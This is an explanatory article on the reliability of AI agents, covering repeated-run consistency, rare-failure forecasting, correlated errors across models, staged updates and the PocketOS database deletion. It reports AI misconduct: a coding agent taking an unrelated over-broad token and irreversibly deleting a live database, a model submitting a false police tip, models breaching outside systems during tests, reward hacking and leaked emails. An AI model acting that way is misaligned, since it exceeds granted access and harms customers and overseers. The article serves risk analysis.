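If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, the probability that at least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) is 99.999 percent, and the probability that all five succeed (pass^5) is about 59 percent. Pass@k suits a programmer who can have an agent write five versions of a function, test them all and keep one that works. A refund desk can't do this, because each run may already have paid someone. If five customers send in the same valid claim, pass^5 is the probability that all five get the right answer.

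An average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k for a whole set of tasks. Suppose one agent has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90 percent, but pass^5 is 59 percent for the first agent and 90 percent for the second.

Real agents fall in between. Khanal and colleagues cite a result from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of single attempts at retail tasks but succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25 percent of the tasks. If its chance of success had been 61 percent on every task, it would have succeeded all eight times on only about 2 percent of them. GPT-4o must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

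Their own study provides less evidence on this point. It defines pass^k as its central measure and ran each task three times per set-up, but its main results are averages over single attempts. Its "variance amplification factor" measures how much more success varies across longer tasks than across shorter ones, not how much it varies across repeated runs of one task. The strongest models have the highest values, which the paper interprets as a sign of capability, but most of this follows from the success rates alone. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 94 percent of the shorter tasks and 83 percent of the longer ones. The variance of a yes-or-no result is about 2.4 times as high at 83 percent as at 94, close to the reported factor of 2.6.

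### The Princeton study of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, did compare repeated runs. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that can browse the web and handle files. From τ-bench they used 26 airline tasks, after other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Each agent attempted each task five times. Their score for outcome consistency is

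C = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of successful runs on task t. With five runs, a task can contribute only three different values.

| Successful runs out of 5 | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

If the support agent approves the same valid refund in three runs and refuses it in two, that task adds almost nothing to the consistency score. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Using five runs also makes agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 by chance.

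Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and newer ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but the combined reliability score, which includes consistency but not safety, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

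Some parts of reliability did improve. Recent models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. They also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, such as those on unauthorized changes and identity checks. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Better calibration is less useful if a model can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. A support agent that states 80 percent confidence in every claim, and gets 80 percent of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its manager can't tell which claims to pass to a human. Models' ability to separate successes from failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

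The study also compared the actions within runs and found that agents chose similar types of action each time but varied the order. Suppose one run of the support agent looks up the order, reads the policy, checks the customer's history and pays, while another checks the history before reading the policy. The runs get a perfect score for the mix of actions, which is identical, but only 0.5 for order, because turning one sequence into the other takes two changes in four steps. This difference is probably harmless, but it would matter if the agent paid before reading the policy, and the score for the mix would still be perfect.

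The evidence for the flat trend in consistency is limited. The study covers two benchmarks, with one version of the surrounding software for each, and includes only 26 airline tasks. GAIA agents use the live web, so some differences between runs may come from the pages they visited.

The temperature settings are a bigger problem. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, to exclude random sampling, which they say may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to work well. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at their providers' defaults. Their results may therefore include sampling variation that the older models' results don't. Since reasoning models are more common among the newer releases, this could hide some progress in reliability.

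### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A pass-or-fail score treats all failures alike. If the support agent refuses a valid refund in one run and pays twice the amount in the next, it has failed both times and counts as perfectly consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at whether a model's errors resemble each other. The paper, published in January by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, uses a standard formula from statistics:

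error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". The table shows this share for three invented agents that should each refund $40.

| Refunds paid | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
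|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $30 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| $30 or $50, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| $30 or $40, equally often | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0.5 |

For systemic risk, bias corresponds to a flaw that all copies of an agent share, while variance corresponds to scattered errors. For multiple-choice questions, the paper applies the same idea to the probability of each answer.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. On the science and general-knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt between samples, so some of the variance there comes from different inputs and not from nondeterminism in the sense used here.

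In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This could be because hard questions take longer and produce more scattered mistakes, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. They split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length, and the attempts at each programming task at the median number of actions. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although its success rate was about the same. Differences between questions therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a model may still write more because a run has already gone off course. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

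The effect of model size was mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, the errors of larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were somewhat more incoherent, though that trend was noisy. Among small models trained on an artificial optimization problem, the larger ones were more incoherent. People surveyed also ranked more intelligent animals, machines and organizations as less coherent, but the survey measured only opinions.

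Averaging o4-mini's answers to the science questions reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, as statistical theory predicts. The bias stayed the same. The researchers point out that agents often can't use this method, because an action in the outside world may be impossible to undo. For example, an agent can compare several proposed refunds before paying one, but it may be unable to reverse the payment afterward.

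### Criticism of the "hot mess" result

The paper concluded more broadly that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics on the forum LessWrong objected. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, published soon after the paper, argued that the technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one, since a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as fully coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argued that the experiments don't establish the conclusion, because an explanation unrelated to the models would also fit the results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objected that the paper uses a single number for failures with different causes and remedies.

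The researchers accepted part of this. One of them commented on the "Hot Mess" critique that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise term, and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety. They later revised the accompanying blog post. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, maintained that the link between incoherence and task length is extremely robust. On model size, he replied that incoherence rose with capability in two of the three settings. But those two were the survey and the artificial optimization problem, and the setting that tested language models gave the mixed result.

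In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the paper's raw data and found that most common measures of consistency improve as models get larger, the opposite of the headline trend. Both results can be true because error-incoherence is the share of total error due to variance. If a larger model cuts total error from 0.40 to 0.10 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, that share rises from 25 to 50 percent even though the model's answers vary less. A company that wants to know how often its agent will do something unexpected needs the amount of variance, not the share.

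The finding on length is less affected by this argument, but all the language models in the original tests date from 2025, and no replication on newer ones appears to have been published. Graham and colleagues ran a different test on current models. They wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, and asked each one 20 times. Another model then grouped the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold together. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means no contradictions. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on narrow bad behaviors, such as writing insecure code, contradicted themselves much more.

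The low figure for ordinary models doesn't carry over to agents, because the questions involved no tools and no long chains of actions. The researchers also say their method detects only glaring contradictions and doesn't prove that the models are coherent. They chose clear questions because even a perfectly coherent model can give conflicting answers when a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the options. The two runs at the start of this section could have differed for one of these reasons. One company policy requires payment when the photo shows the wrong house, another requires sending a third claim to a human, and no rule sets which to follow when both conditions are met. If so, the company could remove much of the variation by rewriting its refund policy, without changing the model.

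## What happens to errors across many runs and many copies

Even with a clear refund policy, a support agent will sometimes get a claim wrong, and a company that runs it in bulk needs to know how often. Suppose each run fails with probability p, regardless of the others. N runs then all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the expected number of failures is N × p. If the agent pays the wrong customer once in 100,000 runs, a test of 10,000 runs has a 90 percent chance of showing no such error. A company with a million runs a day should expect ten wrong payments daily, and a day without any would come about once in 60 years.

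The daily count is also fairly steady. Its standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)), or about 3.2, and the count is between 4 and 17 on 39 days out of 40. A company can plan for errors like these, for example by employing enough people to find and correct twenty payments a day.

### What a clean test can rule out

A test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, then n test runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still has a 5 percent chance of producing a clean test is the solution of

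(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs, a company can say with 95 percent confidence only that the agent fails less than 300 times per million. At a million runs a day, that still allows 300 wrong payments daily. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 runs without a single failure.

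The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the people or programs that grade the test catch only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 600 per million. Repeating prompts causes a bigger problem. A company could reach 10,000 runs by trying 100 different claims 100 times each. But if the failure depends on the wording of the claim, the sample size is only 100, and the limit is 3 percent of all claims. For a fully deterministic agent, the 99 repetitions of each claim add no information.

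### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tried to forecast rare failures from small tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the fact that a query can pass every test and still have a small chance of producing a bad output. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. If n queries have the elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n and the model answers each once, the risk of at least one bad output is

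1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Much of this risk often comes from the few worst queries, and a large deployment will include worse ones than a small test. Jones and colleagues found that the elicitation probability of the riskiest query grows in a regular way with the number of queries. When that probability is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent toward zero by about the same proportion. In the invented example below, each exponent is two thirds of the one before.

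| Queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | −2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | −1.78 |

The researchers fitted this pattern to the ten highest values in each test set. They could measure very small probabilities without millions of runs because a model computes a probability for every token, and multiplying these gives the probability of a given text.

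In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86 percent of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict results for 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low almost three quarters of the time. Forecasts of the total risk, made from 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-hundred problem, but not to decide how many staff are needed to handle complaints.

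The study tested Claude models from 2024. Its deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, while real services answer billions of queries a day. It also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas a real company's customers may start asking for things nobody asked for during the test.

Later work has mostly tried to measure these small probabilities with less computation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) separates studies of rare inputs from studies of rare random outputs. The support agent could have both problems if it always mishandled claims in an unusual format and also made a wrong payment on an ordinary claim in one draw out of a million. For rare outputs, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which steers the model so that it produces bad outputs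 more often, then corrects for the steering. If the steered model produces a certain bad output 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches the model's internal activations instead, and suggests that its estimates could make forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues more precise.

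Finding examples of a rare behavior is still hard. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared methods for training a model to produce realistic examples of a behavior that the original model rarely shows, such as switching languages. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the original model until it has collected some real examples and then trains on those. The baseline works only for behaviors common enough to appear in those samples.

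Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried a more direct approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to count the replies that broke a rule, in order to forecast the rate after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a behavior's rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecast got the direction right 84 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same was at least as accurate on average, because many rates hardly changed.

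The forecast for GPT-5.4 was furthest off on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning a good score in training without doing the intended task) that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. A service with a million conversations a day would have expected 17 cases a day and had 352. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live system, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect simulation, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Agents are harder to simulate than a chatbot because they call tools constantly. The main forecasts also left out traffic from OpenAI's coding agent and from companies that build on its models.

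The researchers also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would appear at a rate of about 0.003 percent or more, the smallest rate they expected to detect. By the rule of three, excluding that rate for a behavior takes about 100,000 conversations in which it never appears. At a million conversations a day, a behavior just below that rate would still occur almost 30 times.

### When failures are correlated

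The calculation of ten wrong payments a day, give or take three, requires independent failures. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two runs, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always fail together. The variance of the number of failures is then

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each of the N runs contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, as in the independent case. Each run also adds r × p(1 − p) for each of the N − 1 other runs it can fail together with.

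Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a day and a failure rate of one in 1,000. It should expect an average of ten failures a day. The correlation between failures, r, doesn't change that average, but it strongly affects how much the daily count varies.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of daily failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 316 |

If each run has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, even a correlation of 0.01 between runs raises that chance to 1.1 percent when another given run has failed. With 10,000 runs a day, this makes the standard deviation of the daily failure count ten times as large as it would be if failures were independent. A faulty component that caused about 110 failures on one day in eleven and none on the other ten would produce these numbers. A complaints desk that can handle 30 cases a day would almost never fall behind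 if failures were independent, but under this pattern it would fall behind every eleventh day.

The same p and r also fit an agent that fails about ten times on every ordinary day and, once in roughly 270 years, fails in all 10,000 runs at once. The formula gives the same variance for both patterns, so a company that has measured p and r still doesn't know how bad its worst day could be. The company can't learn this from its own records either if that day comes once in 270 years.

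Correlation also removes an advantage of scale. With independent failures, a company with a million runs a day should expect 1,000 failures with a standard deviation of 32, or about 3 percent of the expected number, so its losses are easier to predict than a small company's. At r = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3,200, more than three times the expected number, and further growth doesn't reduce that ratio. An insurer that covers thousands of small companies has the same problem if they all use one model.

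### What scatters errors and what synchronises them

Random token selection tends to keep failures independent, because each copy of the agent makes its own draws. Suppose 10,000 customers submit valid claims that look the same to the model, and the agent decides each claim by sampling a single token. The result depends on the probability the model assigns to a wrongful denial.

| Probability of denial | Denials with sampling at temperature 1 | Denials with greedy decoding |
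|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 200 | 0 |
| 60% | about 6,000 | 10,000 |
| 98% | about 9,800 | 10,000 |

Greedy decoding gives every customer the same answer, which is better than sampling in the first row and worse in the second. In the third row, the model is almost certain of the wrong answer, perhaps because someone loaded an outdated policy, so very few customers get the right answer even with sampling. Sampling therefore limits simultaneous failure only if the model gives the right action a substantial probability, and it does little to reduce the repeated errors that Hägele and colleagues call bias.

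Failures coincide when many copies depend on the same model, system prompt, policy document or update. Nondeterminism alone doesn't make a risk systemic. Even deterministic copies receive different inputs from different customers, so they fail together only when those inputs share the feature that triggers the error, such as a date format.

A company can also synchronise random errors by accident. Starting every copy's random number generator from the same seed makes tests repeatable, but it would be a mistake in live use because all copies would make the same draws. An unlucky first draw would then lead every copy to deny the same claim, whichever customer made it.

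Kleinberg and Raghavan developed the theory of this trade-off in 2021, before language models were widely used. When employers all rank applicants by the same formula, each may choose well individually, but as a group they can do worse than if each had used a noisier, independent judgment, because they all make the same mistakes. Researchers call this dependence on one model "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), which summarizes this result, examines how far a learning method can reduce such joint errors while keeping each model accurate.

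### Whether different models make the same mistakes

When companies use different models, a flaw in one model doesn't affect them all, but the models may still have flaws in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one data set, with 71 models and four possible answers per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked at random.

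Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

They then simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model chosen at random, about 20 percent got none. Some applicants are unqualified and any competent employer would turn them down, so the 20 percent figure is not an error rate.

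*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, which the paper calls striking for models from three companies. These correlations don't establish that the models share a flaw, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Three forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Some answers had probably also leaked into the models' training data.

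Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), one of whom also worked on the study of wrong answers, examine this objection in detail in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. If two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly, and their results are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 68 percent of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60 percent of the hard ones right, the two match on 76 percent of questions, even though their results on any given question are still independent. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the measured correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

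Jo and colleagues also found a weakness in correcting for question difficulty. Researchers can estimate how hard a question is only from how many models get it wrong. When the team used only OpenAI's models, which probably have similar training, questions that all of them got wrong looked hard, and the correlation between their errors vanished. It reappeared as the team added models from other companies. If all available models have the same flaw, this method can't detect it. The researchers couldn't determine whether the shared errors in their data came from hard questions or shared flaws.

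When a company's agents fail together, the shared failure matters more to the company than its cause. If two models reject the same valid claims because those claims are hard, customers are still wrongly refused at both refund desks. The cause does affect the remedy, because a second model can help when the errors come from a quirk of the first, but not when the claims are hard for every model.

Studies of similar wording are weaker evidence. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model at temperature 1. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, and the researchers warn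 that a group of models may be less diverse than it looks.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Even among pairs that expressed clearly different ideas, 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some similarity remains beyond a shared topic and format, but no one has measured how similar people's answers would be. The researchers leave open whether the effect is real.

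In both groups' data, a high temperature did not guarantee variety. In the newer set of 750 answers from 15 models, 80 percent compared time to a river. Each answer was sampled separately, but the sampling had little effect because the models assigned a high probability to the same image.

### Shared suppliers, updates and outages

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed update that caused IT outages worldwide. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) notes that important banking and payment services were among those that went down for a time. No language model was involved, but the outages are a well-documented example of a common-cause failure, since each affected organization had installed the same faulty software.

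Calculator hacking is a closer parallel for language models. It arrived with a new model version, so all of that version's users were exposed to it at once. But even at the higher rate measured for GPT-5.4, it affected only about one conversation in 2,800, so the failures were scattered even though every copy shared the flaw. An outage stops every agent that needs the model, so chance plays no part in which ones fail.

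Financial supervisors worry about both shared errors and shared outages. The Bank of England's report describes a scenario in which many banks use the same open-source components, an unnoticed error makes them all misjudge a risk, and the losses lead them to cut lending. The Bank compares this with the 2008 crisis, when many institutions mispriced the same risks. In another scenario, banks rely on a few rented models to serve customers, and an outage leaves many of them unable to make urgent payments. UK regulators gained powers over "critical third parties" in 2023, and the report says that some suppliers of AI models could eventually be subject to those powers.

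The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) covers the whole AI supply chain and finds concentration in chips, cloud computing, training data and models. Some large companies provide several of these layers, so a bank that changes its model may still depend on the same cloud. The report also finds that financial institutions were cautious and made little use of generative AI for critical functions. Its survey drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization, and few respondents collected any data on whether AI leads firms to act alike.

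Participants in an industry workshop warned that similar models could cause correlated errors even if they come from different vendors, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* of October 2025. The minutes record a discussion and don't set Bank policy. In 2026, public warnings put more emphasis on other dangers. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026), a news report on the Bank's July stability report, mentions cyber attacks and stretched share prices. TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has linked cyber risk to concentration, writing that disruption can spread across borders through common technology providers.

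Supervisors have described plausible ways for shared models to cause a crisis, but they haven't measured how likely one is. Their surveys suggest that the data needed to do so barely exist.

### Using more than one model

An obvious remedy is to divide the work among several models. Suppose the company with 10,000 runs a day splits them evenly between two models that each fail once in 1,000 runs, with a correlation of 0.01 between runs on the same model. If the two models' failures are unrelated, the standard deviation of the daily number of failures falls from 32 to 23. If runs on different models still have a correlation of 0.005, it falls only to 28, and adding more models cannot bring it below 23. The evidence on correlated errors is too unsettled to show which case is closer to the truth.

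The expected number of failures is ten in both cases. Using two models doubles the opportunities for a bad update, but each bad update affects only half the customers. Splitting customers between two models is therefore useful if a total failure would do much more than twice the harm of a half failure, as in a payment system, but of little use if harm is proportional to the number of customers affected.

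A second model brings costs of its own:

- It may be worse. If it fails twice as often as the first, an even split raises the expected number of failures from 10 to 15 a day.
- It needs its own prompts and its own 300,000 clean test runs.
- Two customers with the same claim may get different answers because their claims went to different models, which is hard to justify to the one who loses.

The Financial Stability Board adds that too many suppliers can make a bank's systems complex and hard to manage. Picking the best model from each company may also provide less diversity than it seems, since Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make more similar mistakes. However, *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so diversity need not always reduce accuracy.

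A company can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, so the model keeps working if the supplier's service goes down and doesn't change unless the company changes it. The Financial Stability Board counts this in favor of such models. But if thousands of companies download the same model, they all get its flaws, which is the danger the Bank of England describes. A company worried mainly about outages could keep an open-weight model in reserve, but one worried about shared flaws needs a model that makes different mistakes, and it has to test for that on its own claims.

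### Releasing updates in stages

A precaution that takes fewer resources is to give a new model version only a small share of the work at first. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 0.1 percent to 5 percent. If the company switches all 10,000 daily runs at once, about 500 customers get a wrong answer on the first day. If it starts with 1 percent of the runs, about five customers do, and there is a more than 99 percent chance that at least one of those 100 runs fails. This precaution also makes sense for a new prompt or refund policy, which can likewise change the behavior of every copy at once.

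Smaller problems take much longer to find. If the update raises the failure rate to 1 percent, the first 100 runs have a 37 percent chance of containing no failures. If it only doubles the rate, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the company needs about 9,000 runs for an 80 percent chance of noticing, assuming it accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. At 100 runs a day, that takes three months. Giving the new version more work shortens the wait but exposes more customers to any flaw. The company can first run simulations like those of Williams and colleagues, which expose no customers but may miss flaws that depend on live tools.

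Staging also delays improvements. If the update fixes a serious flaw, 99 percent of customers remain exposed to that flaw during the first stage. Staging works only if the company controls which version it uses. If a provider updates a rented model without notice, all of the company's runs switch at once, even if it had planned to start with 1 percent.

Even a slow and careful release can miss a flaw that appears only under certain conditions. If an update misreads dates only once the new year begins, it can pass every stage of a November release, and all copies will then start making the mistake on the same morning in January.

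## How access to data, users and outside systems turns an error into damage

The damage an agent's errors cause depends on what the agent can reach, so a count of failures doesn't measure it. Ten wrong $40 payments a day are a nuisance, but a single error that deletes the customer database may put the company out of business.

**Access to data.** An agent that can read records can disclose them, and one that can edit records can also corrupt them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gave 124 email records to someone who was not its owner, then the full text of nine emails unrelated to that person. Nobody can undo a disclosure. The owner can change a leaked password but not a leaked medical history. Corrupted records can be restored if someone notices the error while a correct copy still exists. If the support agent overwrites a customer's address,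 the company keeps daily backups for six days, and nobody notices within a week, every remaining backup will contain the wrong address.

**Access to users and other people.** An agent can give wrong advice or send messages in someone's name. Wrong advice does harm once somebody acts on it, and ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* mentions a breach at Meta in which a software engineer followed an agent's advice. Once somebody has read a harmful message, the sender can only send a correction. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, 2026. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. If detectives had received it, they could have spent ten weeks on it before Anthropic discovered the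 incident on September 28. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department, which didn't process them because they were incomplete. In both cases, the recipients' own filters prevented further harm.

**Access to outside systems.** An agent can use external interfaces to make payments, delete data and publish code. The company running the agent can reverse a payment only if the bank or the recipient cooperates, and a deletion only if a copy exists that the same command didn't reach. Published code is the hardest to take back, because other people's computers may already be running it. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) describes a test in which a security company's system automatically installed code that a Claude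 model had published.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the surrounding systems as well as the action itself. The same deletion can be permanent on one service and easy to reverse on another.

### Expected loss and blast radius

The blast radius of an action is everything it can damage if it is wrong, given the permissions behind it. With the damage expressed in money, the expected loss per run from one kind of error is

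expected loss = chance of the wrong action × blast radius

A company can add up this product for every kind of error its agent might make. In the invented figures below, the support agent runs 10,000 times a day.

| Error | Chance per run | Damage each time | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy reply that a colleague has to rewrite | 1 in 50 | $2 | $400 |
| Deletion of the whole customer database | 1 in 10 million | $20 million | $20,000 |
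| Deletion with a credential that covers only one customer's record | 1 in 10 million | $200 | $0.20 |

The database deletion is 200,000 times rarer than the clumsy reply, but over time it costs 50 times as much on average. The company would probably not anticipate it, because clumsy replies happen about 200 times a day and the deletion happens once in almost three years. Complaints and monthly reports would therefore lead the company to focus entirely on the wording of replies.

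The average also understates the problem for a small company. An insurer with thousands of clients can treat the risk of deletion as a cost of $20,000 a day, but a company with $1 million in the bank loses nothing for years and then goes bankrupt when the deletion happens.

The two factors also differ in how easily a company can check them. By the rule of three, it would need 30 million clean test runs to show that the deletion happens less than once in ten million runs, but it can find out what a credential permits by reading a list of permissions. Narrower access cuts the expected loss by a factor of 100,000 in the last row of the table, without any change to the model.

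Few figures exist for rare errors with a wide reach. In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems, or about one in 47,000 transcripts. The rate is rough, because the scan missed some transcripts, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them. It also applies only to tests of hacking skills, where the task includes trying to break into something.

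### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted its live database. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X by the company's founder, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
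2. The agent looked for another credential and found an API token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. The token also allowed every other operation on the account, including the deletion of a volume, the storage unit that holds a database.
4. The agent used the token to delete the volume with the live database. It took one call and nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.
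5. The volume's backups were stored on the same volume and disappeared with it. The most recent backup that Crane could recover was three months old.

The next morning, customers arrived to pick up cars at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

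A few days later, Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that an agent made the call with a token that had the broadest possible access, but he differs from or adds to Crane's account on several other points.

| Point | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Every token has full power over the account | Narrower tokens existed, but the broadest was the easiest to create |
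| Confirmation | Railway asked for none | Calls from programs took effect at once, but users of the website had 48 hours to undo a deletion |
| Backups | They were on the deleted volume and went with it | They looked unavailable after the call, and Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters |
| Recovery | Railway couldn't say after 30 hours whether it was possible | Railway recovered all the data |

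According to Information Age, Crane later posted that Railway had recovered the recent data, so the outcome is not in dispute. Crane and Abdelwahab are each partly right about tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and a token for the staging environment alone should have prevented the deletion. But apart from a separate scheme for third-party apps, none of the types he lists is limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. Both men also have an interest in the matter, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab's post promotes Railway's own tools for agents.

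The danger of the interface was already known. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost a volume, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that a deletion by API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Yet Railway restored PocketOS's database after the same kind of call, so that deletion was permanent only in the sense that PocketOS could not undo it itself. The recovery came too late for the people waiting for their cars on Saturday.

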